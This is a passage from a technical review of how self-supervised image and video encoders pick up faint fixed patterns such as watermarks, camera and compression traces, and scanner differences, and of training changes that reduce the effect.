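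Pixel methods can also give a faint overlay more weight than its brightness suggests. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) gives the masked autoencoder's loss as the squared difference between the prediction and a normalised version of the hidden content. The pixel models of Xie and Alanwar rescale each patch separately. After rescaling, a watermark of one grey level makes up half of the variance in a patch of clear sky with a noise variance of 1, but about 0.25% in a patch of grass with a variance of 400. A watermark over large plain areas could therefore affect even an encoder trained on pixels. SimMIM, another pixel method, uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. For two features in separate parts of the image, this reduces the ratio of their contributions to the loss from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1.

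In the mask experiment, the pixel models' accuracy varied by 7 points across the eight masks, compared with 25 points for the latent models. Pixel prediction was 10 to 14 points better when masked areas were easy to fill in from nearby content, and 1.5 to 6 points worse when they were hard to fill in. It is the safer choice when shortcuts are present, but its best result was 5.6 points below the best latent result.

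### Conditions that favour each approach

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) works out when each approach discards an irrelevant feature in linear models. The reconstruction model receives a randomly altered image and rebuilds the original. The joint-embedding model is trained to make the latents of two altered copies agree, and the components of the latent must each have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with one another. This joint-embedding model is closer to VICReg than to a masked JEPA, but like a masked JEPA, its loss depends only on latents.

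The simplest case has one useful feature with variance $p$ and one irrelevant feature with variance $g$. The ordinary random alterations add noise of variance $t$ to the useful feature and don't affect the irrelevant one. A further alteration targets the irrelevant feature, adding noise of $\alpha^2$ times its variance. With unlimited data and room for one feature, their conditions for keeping the useful one reduce to

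$$\text{reconstruction:}\;\; \alpha^2 > \frac{g}{p}\left(1+\frac{t}{p}\right) - 1, \qquad\quad \text{joint embedding:}\;\; \alpha^2 > \frac{t}{p}.$$

The condition for joint embedding does not include the variance of the irrelevant feature, so the feature's faintness gives no protection, as with a JEPA. The two thresholds are equal when $g = p$. Reconstruction needs less targeted alteration than joint embedding if the irrelevant feature is weaker than the useful one, and more if it is stronger.

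With variances of 100 and 1, and with $t$ equal to a tenth of $p$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Useful feature | Irrelevant feature | Reconstruction needs $\alpha^2$ above | Joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strong scene (100) | Faint watermark (1) | No alteration needed | 0.1 |
| Faint object (1) | Strong texture (100) | 109 | 0.1 |

Encoders trained by reconstruction ignore the faint watermark without added noise, but they would need an extremely large amount of it to ignore the strong texture. Encoders trained by joint embedding can ignore both after a mild alteration to the images, but someone has to know what to alter, which is easy for a known colour shift and hard for a watermark nobody has noticed.

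Without labels, a model below the threshold keeps the irrelevant feature even with infinitely many images. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with labels learns to ignore irrelevant noise given enough images, whatever the alterations, because images with the same label have different noise.

They recommend joint embedding for most real images, reasoning that irrelevant content such as the background is usually strong. To test this, they trained deep networks on ImageNet-100 with increasingly severe pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur. Between the mildest and most severe levels, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its linear-probe accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%.

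These corruptions are conspicuous, so the experiment tests only the half of the theory that favours joint embedding. The evidence for the other half comes from linear models on small datasets such as MNIST, where reconstruction did well with weak noise almost regardless of the alterations. That noise also differed in every image, so it lacked the repetition that would let a masked model use the visible patches to predict a watermark in the hidden ones.

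## Faint marks and camera traces in real image collections

Every photograph contains faint traces of how it was made. The colour fringes that served as a shortcut in a patch puzzle come from the lens, and sensors, sharpening filters and JPEG compression also change the pixels in ways most viewers never notice. To an encoder, these traces look much like a faint fixed pattern added as an overlay, because two crops of one photograph share them and other photographs have different ones. Researchers can use them to check whether the effect in artificial datasets also appears in encoders trained on ordinary pictures.

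### Reading the camera from the latent

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 published encoders. Of the 47, 24 learned by matching pictures with their captions, as CLIP does, and 11 learned from ImageNet labels. The other 12 learned from images alone, using DINO, DINOv2 or MoCo v3, which all compare altered views of one picture. The study included no masked autoencoders or JEPAs, so its results for image-only training apply only to methods that compare views.

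In one experiment, the researchers compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet pictures using randomly chosen settings, so the setting was unrelated to the content. They trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder to identify the setting. The six JPEG settings combined three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing colour, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. For sharpening and resizing, guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The best image-text encoders exceeded 80% on all three. Some supervised encoders also did well, mostly those with the convolutional ConvNeXt design, while the image-only encoders generally scored lowest.

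Camera traces are harder to test for because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded camera details, and included no photographer in both the training and test sets. They also covered the central 90% of each picture, which reduced every encoder's accuracy on ImageNet categories to nearly chance. Using the remaining border, most image-text encoders still distinguished smartphone photographs from others with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The image-only encoders and SigLIP, an image-text method, were less accurate.

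A probe can detect a trace that takes up only a tiny part of the latent. Nearest neighbours are a better test of how much the trace matters, because the distance between two latents depends on all their dimensions. The table shows how many of a photograph's nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), where about half would match by chance.

| Encoder | Training | Among 10 nearest | Among 50 nearest |
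|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Labels | 56.8% | 55.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Images only | 58.0% | 54.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Images only | 54.0% | 52.9% |

CLIP stands out, but the other encoders do not rank neatly by type of training. Among the 10 nearest neighbours, DINO is close to SigLIP and above both supervised encoders, but among the 50 nearest it falls slightly below ConvNeXt-L. This test used uncovered photographs, so some of the excess over 50% probably reflects what people photograph with their phones.

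### When a trace changes the answer

A trace that a probe can detect may be harmless. It dominates when the encoder treats pictures as similar because of the trace rather than the scene. To measure how far processing traces have this effect, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the categories of its nearest neighbours, under two opposite arrangements. In the helpful arrangement, training pictures of the right category had the same compression setting as the test picture, and all others had a different one. In the misleading arrangement, the wrong categories shared the test picture's setting and the right category did not.

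With an image-text ConvNeXt, 4 of one test picture's 10 nearest neighbours were of the right category when all the pictures had the same setting. The helpful arrangement raised this to 8, and the misleading one lowered it to 2. Across all the encoders, JPEG compression had the largest effect and the choice of resizing formula had almost none. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, and image-only encoders were the least sensitive.

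These arrangements are extreme because the researchers rebuilt the training set around each test picture. When they instead gave every training picture a random setting, which is more like a real collection, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal.

One test of the camera's effect used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among photographs of other things. All the encoders did worse when those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. An encoder that was nearly perfect in the easier condition could fall below 85%, and the image-text encoders again had the largest gaps.

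### Why encoders keep the traces

Ramos and colleagues suspected that image-only training suppresses the traces because it alters the training pictures so heavily, so they trained image-text encoders on 15 million pictures with and without DINOv2's colour changes, random conversion to grey and blurring. According to the appendix to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), these alterations made the processing settings much harder for a probe to predict and greatly reduced how much those settings disturbed classification. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. Heavy alterations can't be the whole explanation, though, since SigLIP doesn't use them and still encodes less about JPEG compression than other image-text encoders.

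A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), argues that encoders learn these traces because doing so helps them predict labels and captions. For example, web photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, so a network that detects focal length has a small clue to the caption.

To vary this link, they assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings. Each training picture received its category's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to predict the labels.

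At $p=0$, a probe identified JPEG settings only slightly better than chance. As $p$ increased, it became better at identifying them, and also at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the categories. Weak links between JPEG settings and categories did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but strong ones did. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link as the training set, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not have shown this loss.

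The result at $p=0$ may have another cause besides the missing link between category and compression setting. In that dataset, images of each category come with all 22 settings, which trains the network to ignore the setting. Stojnić and colleagues also trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved at a single high-quality setting. This removed the variation in compression as well as the link, yet a probe still identified JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. Such fine detail may also have survived because nothing in training pushed the network to discard it.

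For image-text training, they sorted captions into 6,238 topics and built three sets of 6.4 million web pictures. They measured the link between topic and camera data on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (fully linked). It was 0.255 in a randomly selected set, 0.166 in a set built to weaken the link and 0.396 in a set built to strengthen it. Encoders trained on the strengthened set were the worst at recognising ImageNet categories and the most affected by camera differences. The strength of the link was less clearly related to how well a probe could read the camera data.

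For a supervised ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet, detecting a trace is also separate from being misled by it. The table's "swing" is the gap, in percentage points, between the helpful and misleading arrangements. The "camera swing" is the corresponding gap in the paired-photograph test.

| Version of the network | JPEG setting identified | Camera make identified | ImageNet accuracy | JPEG swing | Resizing swing | Camera swing |
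|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra colour changes, grey and blur | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrective layer added afterwards | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 11.1% | | | | |

With standard training, a probe can identify the JPEG setting at more than twice the rate of chance, but reversing the arrangement changes accuracy by less than three points. The corrective layer in the third row is a linear map on the finished latent, trained against a classifier that predicts JPEG settings. It also weakens traces it wasn't trained on, such as those of the camera.

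The extra alterations also improved the network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs. Training on greyscale pictures probably helps with sketches directly, so these gains don't measure only the harm done by camera traces.

In every version of the network, probes can easily read an image's JPEG settings after the first two of the five blocks of layers. In the version trained on unmodified ImageNet, the settings become harder to read in the last blocks, but they keep getting easier to read when compression is strongly linked to category in the training images.

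### What the weaker effect in image-only encoders means

None of these controlled runs used image-only self-supervised training. Stojnić and colleagues offer two plausible explanations that they did not test. They suggest that DINO and similar methods are less sensitive to the traces because these methods have no labels or captions to predict, and that some sensitivity remains because the traces help match two views of the same picture.

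Contrastive learning gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Suppose every photograph comes from one of 88 equally common camera models, the number in the Flickr test, and the encoder can identify the model perfectly, which gives it 6.5 bits of information. In a batch of 1,024 pictures, about 12 others would still share the model, and by the earlier formula the loss would fall only from 6.93 to about 2.5. The encoder would have to use the scene to reduce it further. Real camera traces are much harder to read, especially after blurring and colour changes, although exposure and compression add some bits.

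These encoders retain faint traces but still organise ordinary photographs mainly by content, so the severe failures seen in artificial datasets don't carry over to them. This limits the claim that faint overlays can dominate learned representations, but doesn't refute it, because the evidence comes from methods that alter their images heavily and from traces that do little to distinguish one photograph from another. A JEPA trained on video, where every frame of a clip comes from the same camera, could behave differently.

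### Hospitals in pathology images

In some fields, encoders trained only on images can still pick up traces of how an image was made. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and scan them under a microscope, and each hospital's stains and scanner give its images a slightly different look. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten large encoders for such images in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Most of the recent encoders of this kind use DINOv2 or its successor, according to Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

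de Jong and colleagues took 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Going by the make-up of the dataset, 21% of neighbours would match by chance on either count, so a ratio below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer.

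Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest, at 0.74. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's latents predicted the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. When a patch's nearest neighbours in those latents indicated the wrong cancer type, the closest of them came from the patch's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with an expected 20%.

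The centre dominates Phikon-v2's latent here, but the cancer type is still readable. Some of the 83% may come from recognising the centre, since not every centre supplied every cancer type. Filiot and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that latents can group by centre without grouping by cancer. They clustered Phikon-v2's latents of lymph-node images and compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the presence of cancer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. Latents from three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cloud, which suggests that the scanner matters more than differences between their patients.

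After fine-tuning that made the encoder less sensitive to scanners and stains, the clusters scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although none of these hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. On a separate collection of 16 datasets, the average score of a linear probe rose only from 79.3 to 80.7. Evidently, a linear probe could already read much of the useful information before fine-tuning, even though that information had little influence on which images the encoder placed close together. In a similar study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning also made every encoder tested more robust to differences between centres, with little change in how well neighbours matched by class.

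In pathology, the ranking of the training methods is also reversed. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) finds that two image-text encoders, CONCH and KEEP, encode the centre less strongly than all the image-only encoders in its comparison. One possible reason is that a caption about a tumour contains little information about the scanner, whereas two crops of one slide always come from the same scanner. Tissue patches also look much more alike than holiday photographs, so a difference in stain can easily stand out. Many stain differences are visible to the eye, so the pathology results concern constant features in general more than faint ones.

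### Watermarks, logos and burned-in text

Web collections also contain true overlays. In ImageNet, Chinese watermarks are especially common on pictures of cartons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random seven-character strings to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how 20 standard ImageNet networks responded, to check which other categories watermarks affect.

Nearly all the networks had category outputs that reacted strongly to Chinese characters, including outputs for categories unrelated to writing, such as "broom" and "apron". In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Bykov and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered performance on ImageNet by an average of 10.6%.

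When a DenseNet-161 network was reused for another dataset, leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to watermarks greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermarks. Leaving out up to 10% caused no significant loss of accuracy. The watermark could therefore be detected from some of the features, but it did not dominate the representation.

These networks learned from labels, so detecting a watermark improves their predictions if the mark is more common in one category. A rare watermark is much less useful in contrastive training on images alone. If 1% of pictures carry the mark, its presence or absence provides only 0.08 bits on average, far fewer than the random codes and one-off patches that disabled SimCLR.

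Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, compared CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text, with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained on images alone. They used ordinary ImageNet pictures and a method that traces the similarity of two latents back to parts of the images. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' came from the trucks. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, CLIP's accuracy at distinguishing eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

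The image-only encoders had a different weakness. When they compared pictures of people holding fish, the similarity came from the people. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to random cropping, since a person in the middle of the picture usually appears in both crops. A logo in the corner often does not, which may be why these encoders used it less.

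Burned-in text can cause more serious errors in medicine. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined PubMedCLIP, a medical image-text encoder, on chest X-rays from two sources. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. But on the more varied source, accuracy was only 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease. The similarity between two infected patients' X-rays came from text-like annotations on both images.

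Some developers remove burned-in text before training. *USF-MAE* (2025) used text recognition and colour filters to find labels, arrows and measurements in about 370,000 ultrasound images, then painted over them before training a masked autoencoder. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that the text would have harmed the encoder. A direct test would train the same encoder on the images with and without the text. The PubMedCLIP result shows that burned-in text harmed an image-text encoder, but the same may not hold for image-only training. None of this evidence comes from surveillance or wildlife cameras, where a running timestamp in every frame would be close to the predictable overlays that theory suggests are risky.

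### Symbols on chest X-rays

Training on captions can also make an encoder less dependent on a mark. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) gave each of five lung and heart conditions its own symbol. They added symbols to 90% of their training X-rays, and the symbols matched the patient's conditions in 90% of those. They trained one ResNet-50 on condition labels and another on the radiologists' reports, in the style of CLIP. They then fine-tuned both on a small set of labelled X-rays without symbols.

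The table shows how well each network ranked patients with a condition above those without it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. In the misleading test, only patients without the condition had the symbol for it.

| Network trained with symbols | No symbols | Correct symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
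| Labels, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Image-text, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Before fine-tuning, the image-text network was only somewhat more robust to the misleading symbols. Its score of 0.165 is far below chance, so it had learned to use them. This makes sense because a symbol that reveals the condition also helps the network find the right report.

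The large difference appears after fine-tuning, when the image-text network mostly recovers and the supervised network does not. Palepu and Beam conclude that image-text training makes shortcuts easier to unlearn. But they gave the image-text network a new output layer for fine-tuning, while the supervised network kept the one trained on the symbols, which may explain part of the difference. The study also didn't include a network trained on images alone, so it doesn't show how the symbols would have affected image-only self-supervision.

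### Patterns designed to make images useless

Some people add faint patterns to images to stop others from training on them. These "availability poisons" change each image so slightly that it still looks normal, but a classifier trained on the images learns the patterns and fails on clean images. Most poisons target training with labels. *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether self-supervised training resists seven kinds of poison.

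The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on poisoned images from 100 ImageNet categories. The second column of results is for supervised training with SimCLR's random augmentations. VESPR is the defence that Styborski and colleagues propose.

| Poison | Supervised | Supervised, SimCLR's alterations | SimCLR | VESPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77.7% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
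| Adversarial | 8.2% | 16.5% | 41.8% | 48.7% |
| Contrastive | 57.5% | 60.4% | 14.8% | 54.4% |
| Convolution-based | 6.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% | 45.2% |
| Linearly separable | 6.6% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 56.3% |
| One pixel | 51.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| Robust unlearnable | 14.2% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Unlearnable | 6.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 49.3% |

Most of the poisons harm SimCLR much less than they harm ordinary supervised training. The exception is the contrastive poison, designed to target methods like SimCLR, which cuts SimCLR's accuracy to 14.8% and harms the supervised network far less. A faint pattern can therefore severely damage image-only training on real photographs when someone optimises it for that purpose.

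The adversarial, contrastive and unlearnable sets contained 26,000 pictures, compared with 130,000 for the clean set, so part of the loss for these three poisons comes from having less data. This does not affect comparisons within a row.

SimCLR's alterations account for much of its resistance. Averaged over every poison except the contrastive one, supervised training scores 15% without the alterations and 38% with them, while SimCLR scores 51%. Adding the alterations to supervised training therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap, which supports the explanation Ramos and colleagues gave for camera traces. The rest seems to come from the training objective, since a pattern shared by a whole category helps predict the label but does little to tell two pictures in that category apart.

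The accuracy figures don't show how much of the scene is missing from SimCLR's latents. Styborski and colleagues say that the latents contain both real and poisoned features, and that the errors occur because the classifier on top relies on the poisoned ones. If so, a classifier trained on clean pictures might still recover some information about the objects. Their measurements are consistent with this partial effect. The average similarity between the latents of a picture with and without the poison was 0.86 for SimCLR and 0.70 for supervised training, where 1 means that the poison doesn't change the latent's direction.

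VESPR uses the supervised classifier's weakness to find the poison. Let $f$ be the encoder, $c$ a classifier on top of it, and $x$ one view of a picture with label $y$. At each step, VESPR searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's error:

$$\delta^\star = \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255}{\arg\max}\; \ell_{\text{label}}\big(c(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

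Each colour value can change by at most four levels out of 255. Because the classifier quickly learns to rely on the poison, the most damaging change tends to disrupt it. The encoder then trains on the altered view, using a weighted sum of the contrastive and label losses. This method resembles the lens that hides shortcuts in puzzle tasks, but it calculates the change directly instead of training a second network to produce it.

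SimCLR's accuracy averaged 46.1% over the seven poisons, with a worst result of 14.8%, while VESPR averaged 55.4%, with a worst result of 45.2%. Combining the contrastive and label losses without the adversarial changes gave an average of 51.2%, but a worst result of only 21.8%. Replacing those changes with random noise raised the worst result only to 24.0%, so it matters that the changes target what the classifier relies on.

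VESPR needs labels to find the damaging changes, so it is not purely self-supervised. Styborski and colleagues also tested a version without labels, which chooses changes that increase the contrastive loss. Its worst result, 31.8%, was better than SimCLR's, but its average, 44.8%, was slightly lower. Its accuracy after training on clean pictures fell from 71.0% to 60.9%.

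## Changing training so that a constant pattern earns nothing

A fixed pattern stays the same across the frames of a clip while the scene changes, and training can use that difference. MotionJEPA subtracts one frame from the next. Other methods compare each frame only with frames from the same clip, require that a robot's action be recoverable from the latent, add another training target for the encoder, or change the overlay in the training data.

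### Negatives from the same clip

Contrastive training on video asks the model to pick out the real next frame from several candidates. The wrong candidates, or negatives, normally come from other clips. Each clip has its own fixed pattern, so the pattern alone gives the answer away. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, published in June 2026, Gulati and Nemenman take the negatives from the same clip instead. If $z_t^{(n)}$ is the latent of frame $t$ in clip $n$, the two sets of negatives for that frame are

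$$\text{other clips: } \{z_t^{(m)} : m \neq n\}, \qquad \text{same clip: } \{z_{t'}^{(n)} : t' \neq t\}.$$

The InfoNCE loss stays the same. If the latent records only the fixed pattern and the clip has 17 frames, all 17 candidates get the same score and the loss is $\ln 17$, or 2.83, which is no better than giving every image the same latent. Adding the pattern to a latent that already records the ball doesn't lower the loss either. With a plain dot-product score, the pattern adds the same amount to every candidate's score and cancels out. If training scales latents to length 1, the pattern even increases the loss, because it makes the candidates' latents more similar.

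Gulati and Nemenman tested this on two systems. The first is the SimCLR version of the JEPA that Sobal and colleagues trained on the moving dot. The second, DySIB, learns from 1,000 real videos of a swinging pendulum, each 60 frames long. It encodes two consecutive frames at a time and predicts the latent of the next two. A probe estimates the dot's position or the pendulum's angle, and the benchmark is the same encoder trained directly on the true values.

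With negatives from other clips, both systems roughly matched the benchmark under resampled noise, but under fixed noise their errors rose towards chance level as the noise grew stronger. With negatives from the same clip, their errors stayed close to the benchmark for both kinds of noise at every strength.

The failure is visible in a pendulum encoder with a two-dimensional latent. Without noise, the latents form a ring, and position on the ring gives the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise and the usual negatives, the ring breaks into clusters for individual clips. Each clip's latents still trace an arc as the pendulum swings, but the arcs don't line up. The encoder therefore keeps some of the motion but encodes it differently in each clip, so a single probe can't use it across all clips. Using negatives from the same clip restores the ring.

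The two systems differ in their encoders, predictors, scores and data, so their shared failure is good evidence that the choice of negatives is responsible. The results depend on generous tuning. For each condition in the dot experiment, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and reported the one with the lowest probe error, which requires knowing the true positions. They did this for both kinds of negatives, so the comparison between them is fair.

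### Drifting noise and running clocks

Gulati and Nemenman also varied how quickly the noise changes. Let $u_t$ be how far the noise at one pixel lies above or below its average in frame $t$. Then

$$u_t = \alpha\,u_{t-1} + e_t\sqrt{1-\alpha^2},$$

where $e_t$ is a fresh random draw with an average of zero. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives resampled noise and setting it to 1 gives fixed noise. In between, the noise drifts, with a correlation time of $-1/\ln\alpha$ frames. An $\alpha$ of 0.94, for example, gives about 16 frames, nearly the length of a clip in the dot experiment.

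With the usual negatives, the error rose steadily with the correlation time, and longer clips did not reduce it. When the negatives came from the same clip, the error was low for very short and very long correlation times but peaked when the correlation time was close to the length of the clip. Such noise changes enough during a clip to tell its frames apart but slowly enough to be predictable, so recording it again lowers the training loss. The peak was small until the noise became about twice as bright as the dot, and it shrank as clips grew longer.

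A running clock should cause more trouble than drifting noise, though these experiments did not include one. A clock differs in every frame and is perfectly predictable, so an encoder can use it to identify the right frame without encoding the dot's position.

Negatives from the same clip can even create this shortcut. Suppose each clip has a frame counter that starts at zero. The usual negatives come from the same time step of other clips, so they show the same count as the correct frame, and the counter doesn't help distinguish them. If the negatives come from the same clip instead, every frame has a different count, and the counter always identifies the correct one. A clock that shows only whole seconds is less likely to create the shortcut. At 24 frames per second, 17 frames last 0.7 seconds, so the display changes at most once and behaves almost like a fixed pattern.

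### Useful facts that stay constant

Negatives from the same clip give the encoder no more reason to record a wall, an object's colour or a person's identity than to record a watermark, because all of these stay the same throughout a short clip. Robinson and colleagues' theorem about hard negatives applies here. It shows that every optimal encoder suppresses a feature that all the candidates share. Gulati and Nemenman probed only for the moving dot and the pendulum's angle, so they did not measure this loss.

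They suggest mixing the two kinds of negatives. With 16 negatives from the same clip and 255 from other clips, an encoder that records only constant content can, at a low temperature, reduce the loss from $\ln 272$, or 5.61, to $\ln 17$, or 2.83. To reduce it further, the encoder has to record something that changes. Like implicit feature modification, the mixture encourages the encoder to keep both kinds of feature. But encoding the watermark then lowers the loss again, as does encoding the wall, and a small latent may not have room for everything.

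The clips also have to show enough movement, because frames in which the ball hardly moves offer nothing useful to compare. Regular movement can also be a problem. A pendulum returns to the same position after each full swing, so training would push apart the latents of identical images. Gulati and Nemenman advise limiting such clips to one period. Their remedy of replacing the negatives also applies only to contrastive losses, since a JEPA with VICReg or SIGReg has no negatives.

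### Predicting the action

Robot recordings usually include the commands the robot received, and a fixed pattern contains no information about them. An inverse-dynamics model, a small added network $I$, therefore has to work out the action $a_t$ from the latents of two consecutive frames. Zhang and colleagues added this task to *H-JEPA* to train on DROID, where SIGReg alone had let the background take over. The extra loss is

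$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an action. If the latent records only the background, the best $I$ can do is guess the average action for that background. The loss then cannot fall below the remaining variance of the actions, which is 1 if they have unit variance and don't depend on the background. With a weight of 50, ignoring the robot costs 50. In the main version of *H-JEPA*, SIGReg adds no penalty at all for a latent that stays constant throughout a clip.

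DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues compared the planned path of the robot's hand with the path a human operator steered. A perfect match scores 100%, a motionless robot scores 0%, and anything worse than not moving scores below 0%. The table also shows how much the predictions changed when the researchers swapped in actions from another clip, and how much of the latent's variance came from changes within clips.

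| Added term | Path score | Effect of swapping actions | Variance within clips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −81.0% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Reward for change, weight 0.05 | 2.4% | 0.30 | 17% |
| Reward for change, weight 0.5 | −15.2% | 0.21 | 84% |
| Reward for change, weight 5 | −6.0% | 0.53 | 92% |
| Action prediction | 30.7% | 0.28 | 12% |

Action prediction clearly helped, though 30.7% is still far from the operator's path, and 88% of the variance was still between clips. The action-prediction term makes the encoder keep information about the robot but doesn't make it discard the background. A running clock could stay in the latent for the same reason.

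The middle rows show an attempt to do without recorded actions by rewarding latents that change from frame to frame. The predictor still used the actions, but the plans were no better than standing still, within measurement error. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a ratio $\theta$, the share of a feature's movement that the predictor cannot predict. A reward with weight $w$ makes a feature preferable to a constant background if $\theta$ is below $w$. The ratio is 0 for a perfectly controlled arm and 0.5 for a resampled pattern. They measured 0.51 for the features of the encoder trained with action prediction, so a weight high enough to favour those features would also favour resampled noise. A clock has a $\theta$ of 0, so the reward would favour it at any positive weight.

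### Reading the action from the change in the latent

*Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the action decoder only the difference $z_{t+1}-z_t$. In practice, the decoder predicts five actions from the change over five steps. An ordinary inverse-dynamics model receives both latents and might pick up clues to the action from the second one alone. Subtraction makes this harder. It also cancels any number in the latent that records a fixed pattern, much as MotionJEPA's subtraction cancels a fixed pattern in the pixels.

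The loss in *Delta-JEPA* is the prediction error plus the weighted action error, with no separate anti-collapse term. This could help with faint overlays, because a fixed pattern lowers neither error, whereas VICReg and SIGReg reward anything that makes the latents vary, including a watermark. The advantage is theoretical, since the planning tests used the ordinary images of four simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three seeds.

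| Training | Two rooms | Two-jointed arm | T-shaped block | Cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeWorldModel (no action prediction) | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 |
| Action from both latents | 95.9 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Action from the change | 100.0 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 |

Predicting the action helped a lot in the two-room and cube tasks. Using the change between latents instead of both latents made a large difference only with the T-shaped block, while the gain for the arm and the cube was about one point or less. The best evidence that action prediction protects against a fixed background is still the wood-texture experiment by Karmann and colleagues.

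The two papers report different results on whether action prediction alone can prevent collapse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their model nearly collapsed without the action term and was stable when the term's weight was large enough. In *H-JEPA*, every model trained on DROID without SIGReg collapsed, whatever the weight of the action term, and the effective rank of the latents was at most 14 out of a possible 384. The different decoder or the much more varied recordings could explain the difference, but neither paper separates the two.

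### Things the agent does not affect

Training this way mainly rewards the encoder for keeping whatever reveals the action, starting with the robot's own body. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe located the agent more accurately in *Delta-JEPA*'s latents than in LeWorldModel's (errors of 0.004 and 0.017), but located the block less accurately (0.189 and 0.041). A nonlinear probe could still locate the block well, and *Delta-JEPA* also planned better, so the drop in linear probe accuracy did little harm here. In the cube task, *Delta-JEPA* encoded the object's position far better than LeWorldModel did. This may be because the gripper carries the cube, while the T-shaped block moves only when pushed.

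The danger is greater for objects that matter but never respond to the agent. Action prediction lost the ball in Pong and the stationary dot, and in Pendharkar's study it lost a cue that determined the right action.

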